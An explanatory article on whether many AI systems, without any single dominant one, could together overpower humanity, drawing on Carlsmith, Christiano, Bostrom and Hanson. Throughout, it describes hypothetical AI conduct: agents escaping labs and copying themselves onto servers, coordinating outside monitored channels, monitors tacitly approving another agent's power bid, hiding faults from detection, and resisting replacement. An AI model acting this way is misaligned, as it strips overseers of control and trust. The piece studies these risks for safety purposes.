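# Collective advantage of AI systems over humanity without a single dominant system

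## Decisive strategic advantage and the case of many AI systems

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is a position from which an actor could take control of the world, or disempower all humans, if it tried. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its standard definition in 2014, in a book on superintelligent machines. Writers on AI risk have since usually pictured one AI system pulling so far ahead that nobody can stop it. They have paid less attention to the possibility that many distinct AI systems might together have more power than humanity, even if none could dominate alone. "Advantage" may not be the right word for that situation, because an advantage normally belongs to an actor, and a group of AI systems with different makers and goals may not count as one.

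### The original definition

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes this definition and adds the requirement that the holder have effective countermeasures against every move its opponents could make. Both definitions concern ability, so an actor could hold a DSA for years without using it.

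The holder of a DSA need not be a machine. According to *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, Bostrom pictured humans, governments, computers and emulated brains (software copies of human brains) as rivals in one contest. Writers on national security mostly apply the term to states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that expects sufficiently advanced AI to produce new weapons and other technologies that give their owner a DSA. It cites the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of only months could be enough.

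Whether an AI system has a DSA also depends on its opposition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, points out that technology that could dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since a ruler has to withstand future attacks as well as present ones. An AI system that could wipe out humanity and itself together would not meet Bostrom's definition, which is a good reason to count the power to disempower all humans as a DSA too. Disempowerment here means a lasting loss of nearly all humans' ability to influence what happens to them.

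There is no clear historical example of a decisive strategic advantage. In the comments under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, one reader proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions. Others objected that disease, hostage-taking and large numbers of local rebels had helped the Spaniards. A later commenter replied that an AI system would also find local allies. The commenters did not settle whether the advantage belonged to the Spaniards or to the coalition around them, and the same uncertainty applies to AI systems.

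### Models, instances and agents

Counting AI systems requires distinguishing models from instances. A model is the trained program, stored as a very large set of numbers. An instance is one running copy of it, and a company can run many instances of one model at once. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by acting. Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, loosely describes agency as pursuing objectives guided by some model of the world. For example, a person who wants to visit New York buys a ticket and sets an alarm.

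Several instances may form a single agent if they share goals and origin. Ten thousand copies of one model, all working toward the same outcome in the world, are one agent, so if they took over, it would be a takeover by a single agent. Two models from rival companies are separate agents even if their goals look alike, and so are two copies of one model that each care only about their own survival.

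An AI system is misaligned when its goals conflict with what its developers or users intend. Unlike faulty machinery, a misaligned agent might well try to gain power, because power is useful for almost any goal. Carlsmith calls this an instrumental incentive. He notes that nuclear contamination, by comparison, is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread.

### Singletons, unipolar worlds and multipolar worlds

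Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, had already named the outcome that a DSA might lead to. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Examples would include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nothing else could threaten. As *Don't Fear the Reaper* reconstructs the later argument, a machine improves its own intelligence at an accelerating rate, gains a DSA, and then determines the fate of humanity.

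Bostrom says that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents with disparate goals, as a liberal democracy does. He also describes two ways a singleton could form without a conqueror. All sufficiently advanced agents might come to hold the same basic values, or a moral code might spread because its followers favour one another and punish outsiders, until joining benefits even those who dislike the code. A thousand AI agents bound by such a code would make up a singleton. Bostrom's term therefore covers many AI systems that rule together, but he has no term for many AI systems that push humans aside without any agency at the top.

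A world is unipolar if one actor holds dominant power and multipolar if several actors hold comparable power. Wu Jialin's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), uses a stricter definition of multipolarity, under which the AI systems must have different goals, each hold only part of the world's power, and be unable to destroy or control one another. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) divides multipolar worlds into an "AI-oligopoly" of a few competing systems in a semi-stable balance and a "fully diluted" world of almost infinitely many systems.

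In 2005 Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, states and international organisations. Wu doubts that one AI system would get far enough ahead to dominate. Nuclear fission was discovered in 1938 and the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945, and Wu expects rivals to use similar gaps to catch up, since building a defence usually takes less time than achieving domination. The size of the world economy is another obstacle. Readers in the *Superintelligence 7* discussion debated an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that even then the team would have only a modest fraction of world output, although he allowed that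 a sudden change in which resources matter could make a tiny company dominant.

All of this concerns the balance of power among the strongest actors. A world can be multipolar whether humans are among those actors or far less powerful than them.

### The chimpanzee comparison

Carlsmith took the risk to be that nearly all humans might permanently lose power, whether to one AI system or to many. He wrote that discussions of AI catastrophe sometimes assume a narrower central threat, a single misaligned agent that comes to dominate the world. He compared the broader risk to the position of chimpanzees. No single human or human institution rules the world, yet "the chimps are still disempowered relative to humans". People compete, trade and fight wars with one another, but the future of chimpanzees has still depended far more on human decisions than on anything chimpanzees do.

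Carlsmith's comparison adapts an older one from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and warned that humanity's fate would likewise depend on "the machine superintelligence", a single system. Carlsmith also uses apes, but in his version the stronger party is a population with no ruler.

The change matters for Carlsmith's wider argument, which runs in six steps from the feasibility of powerful AI agents to existential catastrophe by 2070. The fifth step is that misaligned power-seeking will scale, "in aggregate", to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity. He did not assume that AI abilities would leap suddenly or that one actor would be far ahead. He described humanity's position as tenuous once basically all of the most capable AI agents are seeking power in misaligned ways and those agents drive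 and control most of the world's scientific, technological and economic growth. Neither condition requires one system to lead or the systems to conspire. In 2021 he put the probability of the whole sequence at about 5 percent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent, but he did not divide the figure between one-system and many-system outcomes.

Carlsmith himself called the general argument from human dominance over other species "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them. Human control over other species is limited, and intelligence may not be the best explanation for it. Most important in his view, humans can shape many aspects of how they build AI systems, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

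Most of these objections concern why humans came out on top. They barely weaken the narrower point about numbers, which rests on the fact that a species can dominate another without having a ruler. Carlsmith suggests in a footnote that in many habitats, one person with no help or schooling would probably do less well than a chimpanzee, which strengthens the point. The advantage over chimpanzees lies with groups of people and the tools and knowledge they share, and no individual has anything like a DSA.

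The objection about steering does apply, however. Humans can decide which AI systems to deploy and what to connect them to. Carlsmith also expects future societies to have better defences against dangerous AI behaviour, including other AI systems that behave as intended, whereas chimpanzees had no humans designed to protect them. The comparison therefore establishes that disempowerment by many actors is possible, but not how likely it is when the weaker party designs the stronger one.

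### Rival AI systems as a safeguard

Whether a group of AI systems can hold a DSA matters for policy. Suppose power could be measured on a single scale, and humanity holds 10 units while five AI agents hold 18 each. An agent that tried to take over alone would face 82 units of opposition, 72 of them held by the other AI agents, and would presumably fail. The five together hold 90 units. If only a single system's dominance counts as a DSA, nobody in this world has one, and the sensible policy is to keep things as they are. If a collective advantage counts, the same world may be in serious trouble, because humanity's safety depends on the five agents neither joining forces nor crowding humans out while each acts for its own reasons.

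Real power does not add up that simply, and adding it makes sense only for agents that would act together. But people have seriously proposed balances of this kind. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro did so in a 2007 talk at Stanford, part of which a reader transcribed in the *Superintelligence 7* comments. He favoured a large ecology of AI agents and humans under a shared constitution. He said humans would probably be unable to monitor AI systems that think faster than they do, "but AIs could monitor AIs", and each member would have an interest in stopping whoever broke the law. This is a reasonable safeguard against a lone aggressor, but it is less clear what would make the AI members obey the clauses that protect humans if they came to find them inconvenient.

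Wu defends the balance more directly, arguing that the effects of many AI systems may cancel out. One system might block another's attempt to exterminate humanity because doing so would help its rival more than itself. Wu concludes that extinction is far less likely than under a single ruling AI, and that humans might even regain some power. In the same dissertation's worst case, however, AI systems rule, treat humans as slaves while humans remain useful, and later ignore them. The cancelling-out argument gives some reason to expect humans to survive, but much less reason to expect them to keep a say in their future, because a system that shields humans to hold back a competitor has no need to consult them.

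The general argument for dividing power among many actors has a similar limit. Bostrom pointed out that in a world without a singleton, a badly governed state may lose ground to others, face intervention, or lose people to emigration. Those remedies work for humans because there are other human societies to go to. They would help much less if every leading power were an AI system indifferent to people.

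*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that misalignment and a vast gap in strength are not enough to guarantee catastrophe. It starts with a world in which humans can punish a superintelligence, then weakens their position in three steps. First, the superintelligence becomes too strong to punish but must still compete with rivals for human output. Next, it has no rivals, which leaves people worse off. Finally, it has no long-term stake in humanity's future. Competition between AI systems presumably protects people only while they produce something those systems want.

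Rivalry between AI systems can also lead to an attack on humans. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) considers two misaligned AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems with broad, roughly human-level ability or better) and notes that one might confront humans first to get ahead of the other. Humans might try to play the two against each other, or the two might collude. The paper does not build a full multi-agent model because that would require a payoff for every combination of choices. It suggests that the result would resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the others whatever they do, or a stag hunt, in which cooperating is worthwhile only if enough others join. In a prisoner's dilemma, the AI agents' own incentives would tend to break up collusion against humans, whereas in a stag hunt the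 collusion could hold once each agent expected the others to take part.

Public debate still mostly assumes a single winner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes President Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and replies that at most one party could win such a race, that the race could destabilise relations between nuclear powers, and that humanity could lose control over AI altogether. A policy that kept the United States and China level would address the fear that one of them gains a DSA over the other, but it would not by itself reduce the risk of losing control, because misaligned AI systems could gain power relative to humans in both countries at once. Carlsmith concludes more generally that questions about which course of AI development leads to a unipolar world "don't settle questions about risk levels".

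### The kinds of evidence

No group of AI systems has ever held a collective advantage over humanity, so all of the evidence is indirect. Some of it is conceptual work on what an agent is and when several agents make up one side (a set of actors whose power adds up in a conflict because they would act together). This work can be used to find confusions in a claim, but not to estimate its probability. Formal models are better for tracing what follows from given incentives, though their weakness is that the modeler has to choose those incentives. Scenario arguments describe ways humans might lose control, which can be coherent without being likely.

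The historical and prehistoric record contains real cases in which a stronger population displaced a weaker one without central command, but the weaker population had not designed the stronger one and could not inspect it or switch it off. Experiments on groups of AI agents study the relevant kind of actor, but on too small a scale, in settings that researchers arrange and with far less at stake than control of the world. Recorded incidents from outside the laboratory are more realistic but harder to interpret, since investigators must often reconstruct afterwards what the agents were trying to do and whether they were working together.

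## Four ways AI systems could have an advantage over humanity

On a common view, developers will have to get AI alignment right on the "first critical try", because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to learn from it. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, placed that try at the first moment when AI systems hold a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) over humanity. Until then, any takeover attempt would fail, but afterwards humans are safe only if the AI systems choose not to try. Carlsmith distinguished four kinds of DSA, and only the unilateral kind matches the usual picture of a single dominant machine.

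| Type of DSA | What must be true | What more must happen for humans to lose | How humans might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from any other AI agent | That agent tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any one agent |
| Coordination | A set of AI agents could take over by acting together, and they are able to act together | All of those agents decide to try, and they coordinate | Rely less on AI agents to restrain other AI agents, and block their means of coordinating |
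| Short-term correlation | Humans would lose if a set of AI agents all sought power within a short period, even without coordinating | All of those agents seek power within that period | Harder than for a coordination DSA, because blocking coordination is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | Humans would lose if a set of AI agents all sought power within a long period, even without coordinating | All of those agents seek power at some point in that period | Notice and correct each attempt before the next one |

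The types overlap. A unilateral DSA is a coordination DSA held by a set with one member, as Carlsmith points out. Agents with a long-term correlation DSA will normally have a short-term one too, since attempts that would overwhelm humans when spread over several years would presumably also overwhelm them if made within a week. None of the four begins at a precise moment, because a takeover attempt has some probability of success, and each new AI system may have a slightly better chance than the last.

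### From ability to attempt

Whether AI agents with a DSA try to take over depends on what they want and what they stand to lose. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith compares their choice to that of an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system, with an even chance of getting away with it. She has to weigh the money and a life on the run against how much she likes her job, how she feels about lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. An AI agent that could take over easily and by many routes can ignore most of this, because it is unlikely to fail and can probably find a route that avoids whatever it objects to doing.

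A coordination DSA is weaker grounds for expecting a takeover than a unilateral one. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith notes that an agent which takes over alongside others with different values will probably end up with less power for itself. He thinks the classic arguments for AI risk pay too little attention to such cases. In the 2025 essay he adds that anyone who predicts a joint takeover must explain why all the agents involved are misaligned, why they can work together, and why they would prefer a takeover to a deal that left some humans with a real share of power.

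Groups of people already hold something like a coordination DSA, at least over individual countries. In Carlsmith's smaller-scale example, any large enough group could rob a man called Bob. Law and conscience help protect him, but so do the difficulty of organising a robbery, the small share each robber would get, and the lack of any reason to pick him in particular. Humanity is a more obvious target than Bob because it owns the computers that the AI agents run on.

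### Relying on AI agents to restrain other AI agents

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI agent can ever take over, by keeping power spread out and defensive technology strong. This could be difficult if an agent can copy or improve itself very quickly, or if it starts far ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a large enough lead may be hard to get. Very advanced AI might defeat an opponent with today's AI but not one whose AI is only slightly behind. Military strength may also still depend mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones.

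Carlsmith similarly argues that many somewhat weaker AI systems will already be at work when the first superintelligent agent arrives. Some will probably work for the new agent's developer, where they may have spent months improving computer security and may help monitor the agent. He says his optimism about avoiding a unilateral DSA "rests crucially" on these other systems, which is also why he is less optimistic about avoiding other kinds of DSA.

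In his 2024 argument, he supposes that developers at some point build an AI agent, Agent A, so capable that only other powerful AI agents can keep it from having a unilateral DSA. It may take a superintelligent defender to stop a superintelligent hacker. If no human understands what an AI assistant is doing, only another AI agent may be able to supervise it, and a country facing an army run by AI may need one of its own. So humans use Agents B, C and D to restrain Agent A. But if these agents are strong enough to do that, all four together may well be strong enough to overpower humans. If they can also coordinate, they have a coordination DSA.

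Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, reached a similar view by considering the economy. He imagined a world where AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades and would fight any war. Few people understand the most important domains, so AI systems do most of the work of catching and correcting other AI systems. Christiano thought that if all of them wanted to disempower humanity, they would quite likely succeed. Even his optimistic scenario includes a point at which AI systems acting collectively could take over, but humans reach it only once they are confident that the systems would not try. He thought humans would probably be fine if every deep learning system that existed in early 2023 turned on them at once.

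Delegation on this scale would be hard to reverse. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano described a society that has handed its work to 100 billion AI "employees". In his scenario, the AIs together form a system much more powerful than humans, which could stop anyone who tried to take the work back.

Suppose humans hold 40 units of power, five AI agents hold 12 each, and the side with the larger total wins. One agent loses to the humans, 12 to 40, even if the other four do nothing. Three agents together also lose, 36 to 40, while all five together win, 60 to 40. Four agents win 48 to 40 if the fifth stays neutral but lose 48 to 52 if it helps the humans, so humans could survive with four of the five agents misaligned if the fifth sided with them. No agent here has a unilateral DSA, and whether the five have a coordination DSA depends on whether they can act together.

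In this example humans can defeat any single agent without AI help, so it is milder than the case Carlsmith has in mind. If one agent grows from 12 units to 45, humans lose to it on their own, 40 to 45, and need at least one of the other agents as an ally. But the five agents together then hold 93 units. The result does not depend on these numbers. If humans need AI agents to stop Agent A, then Agent A is at least a match for humans, and Agent A plus its guards must be stronger still. So as long as power can be added together, Carlsmith is right about the agents' combined strength. It is less certain that humans will need AI agents as guards at all, or that the agents will be able to coordinate.

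### Tools, defences and blocked channels

Carlsmith gives several reasons why humans might manage without AI agents as guards. Some AI systems are not agents, and a system can find security holes without having goals in the world. Carlsmith later added that many protective tasks, such as looking for backdoors in code or judging whether a proposed action is suspicious, do not seem to require planning far ahead. Humans could also use ordinary technology whose workings they can verify. Where defence is easier than attack, weak defenders may be able to contain a stronger agent. People can also do some of the work, possibly with help from emulated human brains, which Carlsmith counts as human.

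In the invented example, such tools would add to the human side. Ten extra units would let humans defeat the 45-unit agent by themselves, 50 to 45. They would still be far weaker than all five agents together, and would need more than 53 extra units to overpower them. In the original version, where no agent had more than 12 units, humans could beat every agent separately but were still weaker than all five combined. So humans can avoid relying on AI guards and still face a coordination DSA, because companies and armies have other reasons to deploy powerful agents. Tools and defences would have to keep pace with the total power of those agents, which is much harder than keeping pace with the strongest one. Carlsmith finds reliance on AI guards "worryingly hard to avoid" if AI development continues unabated, though he does not claim it is inevitable.

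The agents' combined strength helps them only if they can act together. Agents B, C and D might be able to restrain Agent A without communicating with it privately, but a joint takeover might require channels that humans do not monitor. Carlsmith thinks that preventing coordination could be an important defence against agents only somewhat more capable than people, and that researchers have neglected the subject. He expects coordination to be difficult to prevent among highly superintelligent agents, especially in settings that humans do not understand.

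Blocking messages between agents may not be enough. Carlsmith notes that agents might coordinate by anticipating one another's behaviour, without communicating. For example, an agent could make a bid for power, correctly expecting that an AI monitor would recognise the bid and approve it anyway. Preventing this would depend on giving the agents different incentives or making at least some of them trustworthy.

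### Seeking power together without a plan

AI agents might collectively defeat humans without ever coordinating. Carlsmith imagines Agent A escaping from an AI company and copying itself onto servers in one country. Later, Agent B does the same in another country, perhaps without knowing about Agent A. If this happens often enough and humans cannot contain the escaped agents, humans could lose all power even while the agents are fighting one another.

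Many independent agents are very unlikely to try to seize power at exactly the same moment by chance, but they might well do so within the same few weeks if something gave them all a reason. A war, a natural disaster or some other breakdown of social order could make an attempt more likely to succeed, and many agents would notice this at once. A commenter on Carlsmith's post suggested that practically any external event could have the same effect if enough agents started seeking power when they noticed it and not before. That seems to require loose coordination, because an arbitrary event is useful only to agents that expect others to respond to it, whereas a war improves each agent's chances whatever the others do.

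One agent's attempt could also prompt the rest to act, perhaps by weakening human institutions enough to give them an opening. Other agents might join because they feared their own position would get worse if humans caught the first agent, or because they wanted a share of the gains if it succeeded. Carlsmith adds that some might join what looked like a winning rebellion without having agreed to anything beforehand, which would make correlation hard to distinguish from coordination. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* conjectures that if even one AGI among several sees a benefit in takeover, every equilibrium involves some conflict, which may draw in the others. The formal results behind the conjecture cover only one AGI and one human, so they do not establish that the others would join. A visible attempt would also warn humans, who might restrict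 the remaining agents before they could act.

Christiano described a related danger in *What failure looks like* (2019), which Carlsmith cites. Developers train AI systems by keeping whatever performs well. An influence-seeking system will also perform well, because doing so is an effective way to gain influence. At first such systems are useful and look harmless. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, and people deal with the problem. If people handle small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alert them to the larger danger.

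Meanwhile society comes to depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover from many systems failing together, which Christiano called a correlated automation failure. Once such a failure is possible, influence-seeking systems have more to gain from a strong position after a collapse than from continued cooperation with human institutions. He expected the collapse to begin in a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a war or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems go wrong, the disruption spreads, and other systems end up operating in conditions very different from those of their training. Frightened people make further mistakes. Unlike an ordinary disaster, this one leaves behind powerful influence-seeking systems that humans probably cannot get rid of.

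Some of the systems in Christiano's story seize an opportunity, and only these seek power in Carlsmith's sense. Others malfunction, which can leave humans too weak to resist, so a correlated failure might require fewer misaligned agents than if the power-seekers had to overcome humans on their own. The story depends heavily on the claim that society will become unable to recover. Christiano thought a large effort to reduce dependence on automation might prevent this, but that the effort might be very expensive.

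A shock may explain why agents act at the same time, and similar training might explain why so many of them are misaligned in the first place. Carlsmith says that copies of one model are highly correlated in their alignment, and that some correlation plausibly persists between models that different companies have trained with similar techniques. If one company uses notably different methods, its AI is more likely to stay aligned when another company's does not. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines correlated failures among safety methods, comparing seven alignment techniques with seven ways they might fail. Developers hope that if they layer several techniques, one will catch what another misses, but the extra layers add no protection if all of them fail in the same circumstances.

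Christiano wrote that when developers penalise the bad behaviour they detect, an AI system may learn either to behave well or to avoid only the behaviour they are likely to detect. He considered it unclear which it would learn. If it were the second, and every company trained its systems this way, many unrelated agents could have the same hidden fault, and a crisis could give them all a reason to act on it.

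### The time between attempts

The invented world of five 12-unit agents and 40-unit humans also illustrates why Carlsmith separates short periods from long ones. Suppose that containing one agent uses up 9 units of human power, that humans take six months to recover them, and that the agents never help or hinder one another. Five attempts made six months apart all fail, because each agent faces humans at their full strength of 40. If all five attempts come within one week, the first agent faces 40 units, the second 31, the third 22 and the fourth 13, and all four lose. The fifth faces only 4 units and wins, though it may not know the other agents exist. If even one of the five had chosen to do nothing, humans would have survived with 4 units left and time to recover.

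How short a "short" period has to be depends on how fast humans recover. If all the lost units come back exactly six months after each containment, five attempts a month apart still defeat the humans, but five attempts two months apart all fail. If recovery took three years, even attempts six months apart would leave humans only 4 units against the fifth agent, and the five agents would have a long-term correlation DSA.

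Carlsmith reasons the same way about his Agents A and B. Six months between their escapes might give humans enough time to regain full control, but a few days might not. He considers a long-term correlation DSA the more worrying of the two if AI systems ever have one, since even loosely correlated attempts would be enough. But he also thinks it is easier to avoid, because humans have more time to notice and correct each attempt.

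The example suggests that spare capacity and fast recovery would be useful safeguards, and neither requires humans to know the agents' goals. The example leaves out what people might learn from the first attempt, which could help them contain the next one with less loss or shut down the remaining agents. It also assumes that a contained agent stays contained, but one that had copied itself widely might be very hard to remove.

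### Whether this is really an advantage

Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that correlation cases stretch the idea of a DSA, because AI agents that do not coordinate need not be carrying out a coherent "strategy". These cases also fit poorly with Bostrom's definition, which requires the holder of a DSA to be able to dominate the world. After a correlated failure, there might be no dominant party, only several agents still fighting over what humans have lost. In the invented example, the fifth agent beats the humans with 12 units of power, which would have been hopeless a week earlier, and neither that agent nor the group had a plan that could have brought this about.

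Such a case seems better described as a weakness of humanity than as an advantage of the AI systems. Carlsmith moves toward this description in the 2025 essay, which uses the term "global vulnerability conditions" for cases in which humans keep their power only because they succeed in restricting what AI systems can do, because the systems choose not to seek power, or both. The term applies whether the threat comes from one agent, a coalition or many unconnected agents. It is also broader than a DSA because it includes takeover attempts with only a modest chance of success. Carlsmith thinks the default path to superintelligent agents leads to some kind of global vulnerability condition.

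A commenter on the 2024 post raised a different objection, that humans could lose meaningful control before any AI system or group of systems had a DSA. As AI becomes more capable, organisations might favour arrangements that leave people with less control, and a DSA might only follow later. Another reader asked whether any person or group now has the kind of control people worry about losing, and suggested that, if not, "failure to gain control" might describe the risk more usefully. The first commenter agreed that it might, at least in some cases. If humans can lose control before any DSA exists, the first moment at which AI systems could take over may come too late to serve as a warning. In a scene in Christiano's essay, military leaders give an order, find that their automated forces ignore it, and discover that their attempts to respond fail in the same way. The leaders have lost control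 by that point, but they may not be able to identify when they lost it.

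## When many AI systems count as one side

In the invented world of five AI agents with 12 units of power each, the total of 60 matters only if the agents would fight on the same side. To determine this, we need to know how many agents there are and which would side with each other. These two questions are easy to confuse because a group of systems that always acts together looks like a single agent from the outside.

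*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a story set in 2030 to show how hard it could become to count AI systems. A householder lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and works with a cluster of small open-source agents that test the router and look for nearby access points. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody can find the copy that approved the connection. The assistant and its copies might be one agent or eighteen, and the other company's model might be a separate agent or part of the same one.

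### How many agents there are

Carlsmith counts AI instances as one agent if they share goals and origin. The shared goals must be impartial, meaning that they don't depend on who is pursuing them. Wanting the world to have more forests is impartial, but wanting to keep oneself running is not. Shared origin, or lineage, covers copies of one model, updated versions that keep its goals, and new agents that older agents have trained to share those goals. Carlsmith applies the same rule to people, so an altruist and their clone would count as one agent, but a selfish person and their clone would not. Two friends with identical altruistic values would also count separately, because they don't share an origin.

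Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, use a wider test. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of their book's online supplement, they count any number of AI systems, wherever they came from, as a single AI so long as the whole "does not seriously compete with itself as it grows". They think the question of whether there is one AI or many is probably more about words than substance, because AI systems are not evolved organisms with clear boundaries between individuals.

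| Case | Same impartial goal and same lineage | No serious competition |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model with a shared impartial goal | One agent | One agent |
| Copies that each care about their own instance | Separate agents | Separate agents once they compete for computers or anything else scarce |
| Models from different laboratories with similar goals | Separate agents | One agent if they work toward the same end, separate agents if they compete |
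| A model and its successor | One agent if the successor keeps the goals | One agent unless they compete, for example because the old model resists replacement |

Copies that each want to keep running may get along well while computers are plentiful. Carlsmith would count them as separate from the start. Yudkowsky and Soares's test, read literally, would count them as separate only once a shortage puts them in conflict, although the phrase "as it grows" suggests that the test should also consider future shortages.

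Similar goals can themselves be a reason to compete. Two models that each want their own company to earn the most are rivals, whereas two that both want as many forests as possible, whoever plants them, have little reason to fight. Carlsmith would still call the second pair two agents if different laboratories had built them, so a takeover that needed both would count as coordination. Yudkowsky and Soares would call them parts of one AI. Carlsmith says that his argument about takeover works under many ways of counting agents, and that seems right, provided the same way is used throughout. A forecast that "a single AI" will dominate the world is much easier to satisfy if any harmonious population of AI systems counts as one.

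Successors are also hard to classify, because a company may change a model's goals while training the next version. The two models then share a lineage but are not one agent by Carlsmith's test. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine AI systems that agree to build a joint successor with a combination of their goals, or that fuse their minds to avoid damaging competition. A joint successor would descend from all of its makers but not have exactly the same goals as any of them, so it would presumably be a new agent by Carlsmith's test. If its makers then stepped aside, only one AI would remain by either test.

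One model can also contain more than one agent, so counting sets of weights does not show how many agents there are. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* describes a model that developers train in two ways, for instance rewarding its code when the code passes tests and its written critiques when human raters like them. The model can behave differently in the two tasks only if it can tell them apart. If it does, it could be useful to think of it as two agents. *The Pando Problem* says that the same base model can also take on distinct personas after further training or a change of instructions.

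*Discovering Agents* takes a more formal approach, using causal diagrams. The diagrams include the mechanisms that produce the usual variables as well as the variables themselves, and the links between mechanisms show which decisions and which goals belong to the same agent. One example is a simple learning system in which an "actor" chooses an action on the advice of a "critic". The method requires a causal model of the whole system, which is manageable for an actor and a critic but would be very hard to build for the swarm in the householder's story.

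Arbel and colleagues would let AI systems sort themselves into stable units with coherent goals. They want the law to deal with such units because a penalty deters an agent only if it falls on that agent. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", which people would own and AI systems would run, and which could hold money and computing power. The AI managers would have good reason to share control only with systems that shared their goals, since a mistake could hand the assets to someone else. Corporations that chose badly would tend to lose their resources and disappear, and each survivor would come to behave like one agent. The resulting groups might show which AI systems trust one another with money, but they would be weaker evidence of which systems would take the same side in a conflict with humans, since two corporations that compete for customers could still oppose the same law.

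### The comparison with smart people

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI systems would unite against humans. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he attributed to Yudkowsky the claim that all AGIs would naturally coordinate to merge into a single system, and called it quite implausible. He has also accused people who worry about AI of "othering" it, which he describes in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for Quillette, as trying to present a united front against some group by refusing to trade or negotiate with its members as people do among themselves. He expects many organisations to supply many AI systems, each with similarly able competitors, and customers and the law to push all of them toward acceptable behaviour.

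Hanson accepts that a coalition of AI systems "and their allies" might seize human property, and that most humans might then die. But he thinks any coalition might attempt this if it believed it had a temporary majority of force. For example, working adults could try to kill all the retirees and take their savings. He thinks they refrain mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, and because a first seizure might make it easier for a second to target some of the winners. A group can thus be strong enough to win, and have something to gain, without its members acting together as one side.

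Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, replied that some differences do justify fear, such as a neighbour's willingness to commit murder. He thought Hanson was too quick to conclude that, because companies will train AI systems to fit into a human economy, the systems will have roughly human values. He also doubted that laws protecting humans would still bind AI systems that held most of the hard power.

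Matthew Barnett, commenting under Carlsmith's essay, said that this missed part of Hanson's point, which was also to deny that AI systems would form a natural, unified coalition. Barnett compared them to smart people, who could in principle unite and defeat everyone else. They do not, partly because they do not see themselves as a group and because, with such varied interests, they would gain little from uniting. Barnett expected future struggles for power to divide the world along lines other than humans against AI systems.

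If Barnett is right, many takeover stories have a gap. His example is a story by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra in which "Alex" is sometimes one copy of a model and sometimes the whole coalition of copies. A reader who thinks of Alex as one character will not ask why the copies cooperate, which depends on their goals. By Carlsmith's test, the copies are one agent if they all want the same outcome in the world, and many agents if each wants something for itself. In the second case, a plotter would need to recruit other AI systems, and any system it approached might expose the plot. A system assigned to catch deception by other systems would also have no strong reason to switch sides, since it might not think of itself as "an AI" opposed to "the humans".

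Some arguments about takeover state the assumption openly. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, assumes that humans have for some reason built AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and examines whether those systems would succeed. Barnett's objection does not affect the answer, but it does affect how worried anyone should be by it, because a fight between all smart people and everyone else would also be alarming if it were at all likely.

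Another commenter, Nick K., thought Barnett was assuming many robustly aligned AI systems. Nick K. argued that without them, a unified coalition was not inevitable, but the other outcomes might be "functionally the same for us". This is a fair point about human safety, since humans can lose to agents that never cooperate, but it does not support the claim that the agents are a coalition.

### What might unite AI systems

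Smart people are an imperfect comparison for AI systems because they live in families and work in firms with everyone else, have the same legal rights as everyone else, and can't be switched off. AI systems might have similar training, a shared legal position and a common interest in avoiding shutdown or modification, any of which could give them more reason to side with one another than smart people do.

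In a forum discussion of *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, one commenter argued that rival AI factions might never appear, because the leading systems could all be copies of one base model or products of similar training, and so have similar values. The commenter added that even AI systems with different values would probably differ from humans in systematic ways, so an alliance of all AI systems against humans would be the obvious one to expect. The commenter also pointed out that European powers fought each other constantly and still divided much of the world among themselves.

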